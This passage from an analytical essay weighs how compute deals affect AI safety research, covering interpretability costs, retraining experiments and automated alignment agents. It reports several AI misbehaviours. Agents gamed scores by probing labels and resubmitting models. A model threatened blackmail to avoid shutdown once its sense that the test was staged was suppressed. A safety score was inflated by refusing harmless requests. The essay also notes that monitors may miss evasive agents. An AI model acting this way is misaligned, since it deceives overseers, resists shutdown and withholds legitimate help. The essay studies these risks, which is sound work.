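| Keeps all shares constant | 50 / 5 / 45 | 14.4 months | 82% |
| Doubles the safety share at customers' expense | 50 / 10 / 40 | 14.4 months | 75% |
| Keeps capability research at its old amount of compute | 25 / 30 / 45 | 18 months | 41% |

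With constant shares, capability research runs about 1.4 times (the square root of two) as fast. The period shrinks by only a fifth, because a lab that finishes earlier misses some of the growth in its compute. Safety knowledge accumulates at the same rate as before but for a fifth less time, so the lab ends the period with a fifth less of it. The shorter exposure to state risk doesn't make up for this loss. To get back to 75 percent, the lab has to double its safety share, which gives its safety teams four times as many chips as before the deal.

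In the last row, capability research keeps the same number of chips, customers get twice as many, and safety teams get twelve times as many. The same deal can therefore greatly raise or lower the risk, depending on how the lab divides the new compute.

These results rest on the model's debatable assumption that safety learning depends on the share of compute and not the amount. In Gan's second version, the compute-based half of safety learning grows with the square root of the amount of safety compute. The risk without a deal is then 59 percent, and doubling the lab's compute at constant shares raises it to about 61 percent. Safety and capability research speed up by the same factor, so the lab has as much compute-based safety knowledge at each level of capability as before. But it reaches each level sooner, which leaves less time for the half of safety learning that depends on time.

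So a bigger deal with constant shares makes little difference in this version, and slightly more reliance on compute would turn the small loss into a small gain. If all safety learning came from compute, for example, the lab would have the same knowledge at each level and spend less time exposed to risk. The gain could be larger if some important experiments are impossible below a certain number of chips, which neither version allows for. More chips would help less than the second version suggests if safety research mainly lacks people or ideas. The model shows that "our safety teams will get more compute too" is a weak argument for a compute deal, but I don't think it proves that such deals are bad for safety.

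### Objections to a required safety share

Safety research sometimes makes models more capable, which critics can raise as an objection to a required share. Gan estimates the effect by assuming that five chips doing safety research advance capability as much as one chip doing capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes the same ratio when it estimates the effect of its own minimum shares. With a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, the risk in Gan's scenario rises from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. At this ratio, the side effects undo little of the benefit of safety research, but they make the right share harder to choose. Because safety research also brings better models sooner, customers lose less from it than it seems, and a regulator who knew this could have required a larger share and lowered the risk by another five points. Some safety research may have much larger side effects, and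 these results wouldn't apply to it.

Labs could also raise their reported safety share by relabeling work. If projects that could count as either safety or capability research use 10 percent of a lab's compute, the lab can raise its reported share from 5 to 15 percent without reallocating any compute. Even honest labels are imprecise. Gan cites an Anthropic estimate from September 2026 that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, based on best-effort labels for a single week.

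The AI Futures Project proposes making labs publish what they do with the safety compute. Auditors would check that a lab had published its results and most of its code, and wouldn't have to decide whether the work was about safety. A lab that used these chips for capability research would pay for them alone and have to share the findings with its competitors. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if labs misused it, and raise it once the system worked. The main drawback is that labs wouldn't want to use their most advanced code in research they have to publish, so we might learn less about the most advanced models from the safety work. A lab could also fill its quota with large, pointless experiments that are harmless to publish, and I don't see how publication alone would prevent that.

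Even an accurately reported safety share measures only how much compute goes into safety research. In Gan's scenario, raising the share to 14.5 percent reduces the risk from 75 to 58 percent. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the same increase reduces the risk from 98 to 97 percent, although the lab would record the same number of chip-hours.

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the government would cap the risk at perhaps 1 percent a month. A lab would then get credit for safety research only if it reduced the estimated risk. But these estimates would depend heavily on judgement, and the group expects companies to pressure the assessors. An auditor can check a compute share against a lab's records without estimating the probability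 of a catastrophe that has never happened.

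## Interpretability and retraining: experiments limited by compute

Safety experiments range from those that run on a single GPU to those that would need more chips than any safety team is likely to get. Published studies include enough figures to estimate which experiments a large compute deal would make feasible.

### Gemma Scope and the cost of reading activations

A single number in a language model's activations usually has no clear meaning. One explanation is that the model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers, and packs in far more directions than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of features f, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the few that remain:

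f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the W and b terms, and σ sets any feature below a threshold to zero. The training process minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero features)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. If this works, many features correspond to something a person can name, and researchers can check which are active when a model behaves badly.

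For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, Google DeepMind's family of open models. They covered every layer of the two smaller models and a few layers of the largest, and found more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap.

Training one autoencoder takes little compute. Eight of Google's old TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activation vectors for an autoencoder with 131,000 features. At that speed, the 8 billion tokens that most of the autoencoders trained on would take about a day. The suite needed far more compute because it had over 2,000 autoencoders, counting versions with different values of λ. It used over 6 × 10^22 operations, more than 20 percent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

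Google trained the three Gemma 2 models on roughly 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this training took about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, so the autoencoder suite used at least 2 or 3 percent as much compute as the models. Nearly all the autoencoders were for the two smaller models, however, and the suite used about 14 percent as much compute as training those two.

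Storage was a bigger obstacle than these percentages suggest. Eight billion tokens of activations from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes). Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as running Gemma again to regenerate them once. Training one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model at full speed also required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so the team built servers that let several training jobs share the same data.

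The second version was much larger. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to cover all sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. The release also included tools that follow a computation through several layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes these as needing much more compute to train. A cross-layer transcoder, for example, uses features from each layer to predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

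To estimate roughly what the same work might take on a frontier model, suppose the model has 100 layers and activation vectors of 10,000 numbers. Researchers would train a separate autoencoder with a million features at each of three places in every layer. Each autoencoder would have 20 billion parameters. Training all 300 on 8 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the 5 × 10^26 in the example training run from the section on Nvidia. Saving the activations at 32 bits would take 96 petabytes, almost as much as all of Gemma Scope 2. A lab could easily spare the chips for this, so the storage and engineering would probably be harder.

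A cross-layer transcoder for this model with a million features per layer would have about 50 trillion parameters. Storing them at 16 bits takes 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s or 350 Rubin GPUs, and training needs several times more. McDougall and colleagues used special code to keep the number of operations roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the parameters still have to fit in memory. Rubin's larger memory would therefore help even if its arithmetic were no faster.

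It's less clear how much safety researchers would gain from such a suite. Both Gemma Scope papers note that researchers don't agree on a reliable way to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder. McDougall and colleagues also call it an open problem whether these tools beat simpler methods on practical tasks.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried to train models that would be easier to understand from the start. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, which left about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight sets how strongly one part of a network affects another, so a zero weight means no connection. With so few connections, a neuron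 is less able to take part in many unrelated computations.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

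The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the count and cause errors. It did, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers' explanation of the mechanism was correct and not just plausible.

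However, these were very small models doing easy tasks. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. It also had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of equal ability, both to train and to run. A GPU gets most of its speed from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. When the nonzero weights are scattered, nearly every block contains some, so the chip has to process the zeros as well. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on these circuits but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose ones, which can skip zeros.

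Based on those speeds alone, skipping zeros should save time once fewer than 6 percent of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it did so only below 1 percent, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory takes extra time. Training is even harder to speed up because their method calculates updates for all the weights, including those that are currently zero, to decide which to keep. Nvidia's chips can also skip zeros when at least two weights in every group of four are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

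### Whether newer chips help sparse models

Blackwell works much like Hopper, and most of Rubin's published gains are in dense, low-precision arithmetic. A sparse model can still train faster on Rubin if the chip multiplies all the zeros, but a dense model speeds up too, so the 100- to 1,000-fold gap between them hardly changes. Rubin's higher memory bandwidth might help code that skips zeros, but this needs testing. Gao and colleagues doubt that even a chip designed for sparse models could close the gap. Such a chip would need wiring to send any weight to any arithmetic circuit, and the wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for more arithmetic.

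More chips would help with a less ambitious goal. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so a sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26, assuming the penalty stays the same at that size. A lab could run that if it considered the project important enough. A sparse version of the 5 × 10^26 run would occupy the whole 400,000-chip site from the first section for between 4 and 40 years.

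Another option, which needs less compute, is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. The team trained small "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two models, found a feature in the sparse model and changed it in the dense one. Changing the feature for quotation type made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. The effect was weaker in a second test, on colons and line breaks. A lab could train a sparse model only on text that involves, say, deception or refusal, which should take much less compute than explaining everything a frontier model does. Nobody seems to have shown yet that this works on a large model.

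### Retraining to test a safety measure

Some safety questions concern what a model learns during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour notably more common, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakened these effects but did not remove them.

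*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering the pretraining data gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, which may remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. If the model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to teach it that material from scratch.

Both kinds of study need a separate training run for each version of the data. Training on a document spreads its influence over billions of weights, and researchers have no dependable way to subtract it. They have to train a second model without the document and keep everything else the same, including the model's size, the amount of text and the later training. Otherwise they can't tell whether the document caused any difference between the two models. A test of filtering also needs a run that removes the same amount of harmless text, in case removing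 data has an effect of its own.

Researchers who only want to add text can save compute by training one model for 90 percent of the run, copying it, and finishing each copy on different data. Four versions then use as much compute as 1.3 full runs instead of 4. But this only tests the effect of adding text late, and it doesn't work for filtering, because the shared part of the run would already include the material researchers want to remove.

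Repeated runs also matter, because two models trained on the same data from different random starting points get slightly different scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 5 × √2, or about 7 points. A drop from 45 to 9 percent would be about five standard errors, but a drop of 10 points could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to about 4 points would take three runs of each version.

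The compute required depends mostly on the size of the model. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 operations, so an experiment with four versions and three runs of each takes about 2.5 × 10^23. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations for a single run. The larger experiment is worth running because a result from a 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for a much more capable one. Frontier models also get far more post-training, which could further weaken the effect that Tice and colleagues found.

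Preparing the data also takes compute. Tice and colleagues used synthetic documents, and *Deep Ignorance* includes prompts for a language model to rewrite scientific texts as lectures and multiple-choice exams. A team can run this inference on scattered or older chips.

### A frontier result that needed the weights

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method for reading a model's activations as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activations h_ℓ changes the activations in the final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

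J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average covers the current token and all later ones. Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ and then applying the model's final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest scores indicate which words the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked it to think of a sport, "soccer" had a high score just before the model answered "soccer". After they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "rugby". In similar tests with 14 categories, the replacement was among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

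The method could matter a lot for safety testing. In one test, Claude has the opportunity to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 never does so, but "fake" and "fictional" scored highly in the lens before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed patterns like these, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. So its good behaviour in the original test may have depended partly on recognising that the situation was staged. The lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and the model may be representing an idea even when the word for it doesn't appear.

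The calculation probably needs little compute by a lab's standards. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and activation vectors of 10,000 numbers, and the average is taken over 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. The simplest method takes one backward pass for each number in the vector on each prompt, or 10 million passes. At about 2 × 10^15 operations per pass, the total is 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly the same as training a small model once.

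An outside researcher might be able to pay for that, but the method needs the model's weights, so outsiders need Anthropic's cooperation to repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5. They can try the lens on open models, but these may behave differently. In one test by Gurnee and colleagues, larger Claude models were generally better at holding a concept in their activations when asked to, so a small model could be a poor substitute.

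### What 20,000 chips would change

The table uses the estimates above and assumes each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second. Twenty thousand chips is the safety share of a one-gigawatt site in Gan's scenario. The times are lower limits because small jobs can't use thousands of chips efficiently and would have to run side by side.

| Experiment | Operations | On 1,000 chips | On 20,000 chips |
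|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens on a trillion-parameter model | 2 × 10^22 | 6 hours | 17 minutes |
| One retraining run, 7 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 | 6 hours | 17 minutes |
| 300 sparse autoencoders on a frontier model | 3 × 10^23 | 3 days | 4 hours |
| One retraining run, 70 billion parameters | 6 × 10^24 | 10 weeks | 4 days |
| Sparse model as capable as GPT-3 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 1 to 10 years | 18 days to 6 months |
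| One retraining run at 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 16 years | 9 months |

A team with 1,000 chips can already do the first three experiments. With 20,000, it could finish them sooner or repeat them more often, but it couldn't study new kinds of questions. The extra chips matter most for 70-billion-parameter retraining and larger sparse models. Twelve retraining runs of that size would take more than two years with 1,000 chips and about six weeks with 20,000. A large compute deal could therefore make previously impractical experiments possible, provided the safety team gets the chips.

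Even then, retraining a frontier model would be impractical, because a lab would have to give safety research a large part of the cluster it uses for capability research. The lab could instead make the main run part of the experiment, for example by filtering the data for its next flagship model, but without a second run it would have nothing to compare the result with.

### What outside researchers can get

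Public computers are large enough for some of this work. Isambard-AI, a UK government-funded supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia Hopper GPUs. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole machine could finish a 7-billion-parameter retraining run in under three hours, but a 70-billion-parameter run would take about a month. A safety group would be unlikely to get the whole machine for that long, because researchers in every other field use it too. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot gives academics time on government computers and on capacity donated by companies.

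Grants can also pay for chips. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million for outside research, offering grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing from Amazon. These amounts may have changed since. A training run for a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 14,000 hours on one H100, which costs about $43,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. A £1 million grant would pay for around 30 runs if the team spent all of it on compute, and about half as many if rental prices doubled, as they have for some Hopper customers.

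Most researchers may benefit from the tools that labs release. DeepMind used 110 petabytes of storage to produce its Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 3, which anyone can download. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a version with about 262,000 features for most people who want to find features linked to a behaviour. For the 27-billion-parameter model, this version takes up roughly 10 gigabytes and the model itself 54, so a researcher can run both on a single H100 GPU.

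OpenAI released the weights and circuits of its sparse models, and other researchers have already built on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested one of these models and found that a substantial fraction of its nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. Tice and colleagues also shared their models, data and tests, so others can study the effect without repeating the pretraining.

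Anthropic published code for the Jacobian lens and a demonstration on open models, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. These help to check whether the method works in general, but not what Anthropic reported about Claude. With all these releases, the lab also decides which models outsiders can study, which are usually smaller or older than the ones it sells.

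### Experiments that need little compute

Much interpretability research doesn't need a large suite of autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues mention two methods that need less compute. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change the model's behaviour, often calculated as the average difference between its activations on two sets of prompts. Collecting activations for a probe from 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 operations on a trillion-parameter model, or less than six hours on one of the chips in the table. Fitting the probe takes almost no additional compute.

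To train a probe, researchers mainly need access to the model and good examples of the property they want to detect. If the examples of deception in a dataset are all longer than the honest ones, the probe may learn to measure length. A bigger cluster would only train the same flawed probe faster, but a researcher who noticed the problem could fix it by rewriting the examples.

Compute also does little to settle what counts as a correct explanation. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by fixing every part of the model outside the circuit at its average activation and checking that the model could still do the task. A stricter test replaces those averages with activations from other text, and in early experiments it was much harder for their circuits to pass. They think full confidence requires some version of this test. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in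 ways that have no simple description.

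## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: safety work in parallel

Even a small safety experiment can use a lot of compute if a lab runs hundreds of versions of it. Until recently, staff time was the main limit, because a researcher had to think of each version, write the code and read the results. In 2026, Anthropic researchers began giving this work to agents, which are copies of Claude that work for hours or days with a computer, web access and GPUs. Running an agent is inference, so a lab with spare inference capacity can use it for research without hiring anyone.

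### The April experiment

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the first large test on 14 April. A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described a smaller project, an agent that fine-tunes models to fix safety failures.

The April agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

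(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chatbot answers and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

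The success didn't carry over to a production model. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they changed one prediction at a time and watched whether their score rose, which revealed the correct labels.

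### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the same approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix these behaviours in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

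After four agents had surveyed the research literature, five others worked on each failure. Each agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. Another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a late Hopper GPU, and a separate program scored it. The agent shared the result with the other four and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

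Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which rewards progress on every benchmark. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 percent on a third scores 32 percent, whereas the ordinary average would be 55 percent. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, it scores zero.

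The agents found an effective method for each of the ten failures. According to Anthropic, these methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. The top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every case, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

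The training lowered scores for following instructions in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

In a further test, closer to Anthropic's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison seems too generous to me, because the agent was optimising for the same audit that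 produced its score, and the audit covered only ten failures, while production training has to deal with many more.

### Comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The recruits had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

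The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. On deception, Anthropic's headline figures show that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent. But the 20 percent is the average of six human proposals, while the 85 percent averages the agents' final results over several runs. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal between 60 and just over 70 percent.

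Neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary treats this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after every attempt and the researchers couldn't. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check. A researcher who saw such a result might have fixed it by training more gently or adding different data.

The agents' score is also the best of about 150, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest would typically be about 13 points above the true value. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the researchers may not have been the strongest in the field. They conclude that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine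 those methods.

### How the price of inference sets the number of attempts

An agent costs roughly $4 an hour in inference, and the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Eight hours of one person's time therefore cost $1,200, more than the roughly $960 of inference that five agents use in 48 hours.

The number of attempts a team can afford is roughly

attempts = budget / (agent-hours × price per agent-hour + GPU-hours × rent)

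If five agents make 150 attempts in 48 hours, each attempt takes 1.6 agent-hours and costs $6.40 in inference. Half an hour on a GPU rented at $3 an hour adds $1.50. The total is about $8 per attempt, excluding monitoring and scoring, so $10,000 pays for nearly 1,300 attempts.

Inference may be getting much cheaper. On Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call, Kress said token prices had fallen nearly 60 percent since May, according to Observer. Nvidia benefits if investors believe that cheaper tokens will lead customers to use more of them. It is also unclear which models the figure covers. If the average fell because customers switched to cheaper models, an hour of Opus might cost as much as before.

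If the full reduction applied to these agents, the same $10,000 would pay for about 2,500 attempts, a little under twice as many. GPU rent wouldn't fall with token prices, and Kress said on the same call that rents had risen. If rent also rose by 60 percent, the budget would cover about 2,000.

Token prices matter much less when training is expensive. In two longer runs, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and gave each agent eight H100s. At $3 an hour, the GPUs for one of these runs would cost about $48,000. The agents' inference would cost about $8,000 if they used as much per hour as in the smaller runs. A 60 percent fall in token prices would reduce the total by only about 9 percent, although it would also make the audits of each trained model cheaper, since they use inference.

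Anthropic doesn't have to pay its own list prices. It earns almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spends serving customers, so an agent-hour priced at $4 might cost it around 60 cents to supply. When customers are waiting for capacity, though, using that hour internally means giving up closer to $4 in revenue.

### Parallel and serial work

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could, in principle, do months of human research in hours. That is true only of work that many agents can do at the same time. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for computers with several processors, describes the limit:

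speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the fraction of a project that agents can divide among themselves, and n is the number of agents. With 100 agents, a project runs about 9 times as fast if they can divide 90 percent of it, but only about twice as fast if they can divide half.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, made up of 90 days of experiments that agents can share and 10 days of work that only people can do. A hundred agents finish it in 10.9 days. A thousand agents still take about 10.1 days, because the human work hasn't changed. Halving the human work instead would bring the hundred-agent project down to 5.9 days. More agents can also let a lab work on ten failures at once, as Anthropic did.

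Long training runs are one part of this research that agents can't divide among themselves. Each of the five agents could make about 30 attempts in two days because an attempt needed only half an hour of training. Attempts would take much longer for failures that may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, or only in very large models. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment research could therefore improve more slowly than capability research.

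Agents also have to wait for results before they can build on them. Training all 1,601 methods took about 800 GPU-hours, so a safety team with 20,000 chips could have done it in half an hour if it had already known which methods to try. But the agents developed their later methods from earlier ones. In the sycophancy experiments, when Chen and colleagues kept the agents from seeing each other's results, the best method closed 17 percent of the gap instead of 23. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance.

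Human review takes time too. Wen and colleagues found that checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing their own would have, but they expect checking to get harder. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that nobody notices, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. An abstract published by the UK AI Security Institute gives several reasons why this problem may be worse than in human research. For example, training agents to produce work that reviewers approve of leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake, so a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's.

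AI monitors can do some of the review. Chen and colleagues used Claude to examine all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might do worse against agents that were.

Deciding what counts as success may be the hardest part to speed up, because running more agents on a poorly chosen benchmark optimises for the wrong target faster. In one test, agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is reading. The winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. In a larger test on jailbreaks, with 453 scored attempts, improvements on the chosen benchmark also hardly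 carried over to the others.

A similar problem appeared in the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model. The submission with the highest safety score, 48, reached it partly by refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to reject such models, and the best submission that passed scored 22. Without that rule, the search would have picked a less helpful model and recorded it as a big safety gain.

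### When agents attempt a whole research project

The success of Anthropic's experiments depended on having a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without one. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the results.

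Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for inference and separate GPU credits. The agents did all the research engineering themselves. They repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on technical errors.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their inference budget unused.

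A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, except that this agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and had little left to test its best one properly.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The scores were low enough that I doubt bias explains them, but the result would be more convincing if people with different expectations replicated it.

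Some AI-written papers had already done better in ordinary peer review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and the company Intology reported that a main conference had accepted a paper written by its system Zochi with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues give less weight to such cases because developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Conference decisions also depend partly on luck. Experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021 suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

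### Whether compute or people hold research back

Anthropic's staff have given different answers about what limits progress. Tom Brown called compute the bottleneck for all of the company's progress, while Wen and colleagues write that "alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers". Both could be right, because the answer depends on the size of the experiments. Suppose a team has 1,000 chips and can plan and interpret 20 experiments a week. If each experiment takes half an hour on one chip, the team uses only 10 of its 168,000 chip-hours that week, and only more people or better tools would help. But if each experiment takes a week on all 1,000 chips, the team can run only one that week, and the other 19 have to wait.

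The best evidence for a compute shortage in safety research concerns large experiments. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly held back its more ambitious ideas because it lacked chips, and most safety teams can't retrain a large model for comparison. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also ran out of money, which suggests the same shortage, although better planning might have left it enough.

In the studies with agents, ideas and judgement limited progress more often. The Opus agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed with money left in their budget. In Chen and colleagues' run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the best method appeared 80 hours before the end, and 112 later submissions failed to improve on it. Chen and colleagues also restricted some of the agents working on sycophancy to a basic training method. One of these groups made more attempts than any other but closed only 4.5 percent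 of the gap. Allowing one additional technique raised that to 19 percent, and agents that were free to choose their method reached 26 percent.

It's less clear that the missing ideas have to come from people. Wen and colleagues found that their agents did much better when each began with a different research direction. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar results. Agents in both groups could draw on the same published literature, so they were still using many human ideas. The failures also had well-known remedies. On sycophancy, for example, 98 percent of the agents' methods used variations of one published technique.

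Evidence from general AI research applies best to safety problems that can be scored reliably. Making a small model train faster and making it less sycophantic are similar tasks for an agent, because in both it can make a change, measure the result and try again. The evidence applies much less to finding a danger that nobody has a test for, or to judging whether an argument for a model's safety is correct. Kirgis and colleagues' study is closer to that kind of work. One of its two projects, on controlling the personas that language models adopt, came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and is arguably safety research itself.

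I think agents are already easing the shortage of people to work on safety problems where progress is well measured, so compute will more often be what limits that work. Open-ended safety research is still short of people with good judgement, and a larger compute deal would do little to change that.

### The same agents in capability research

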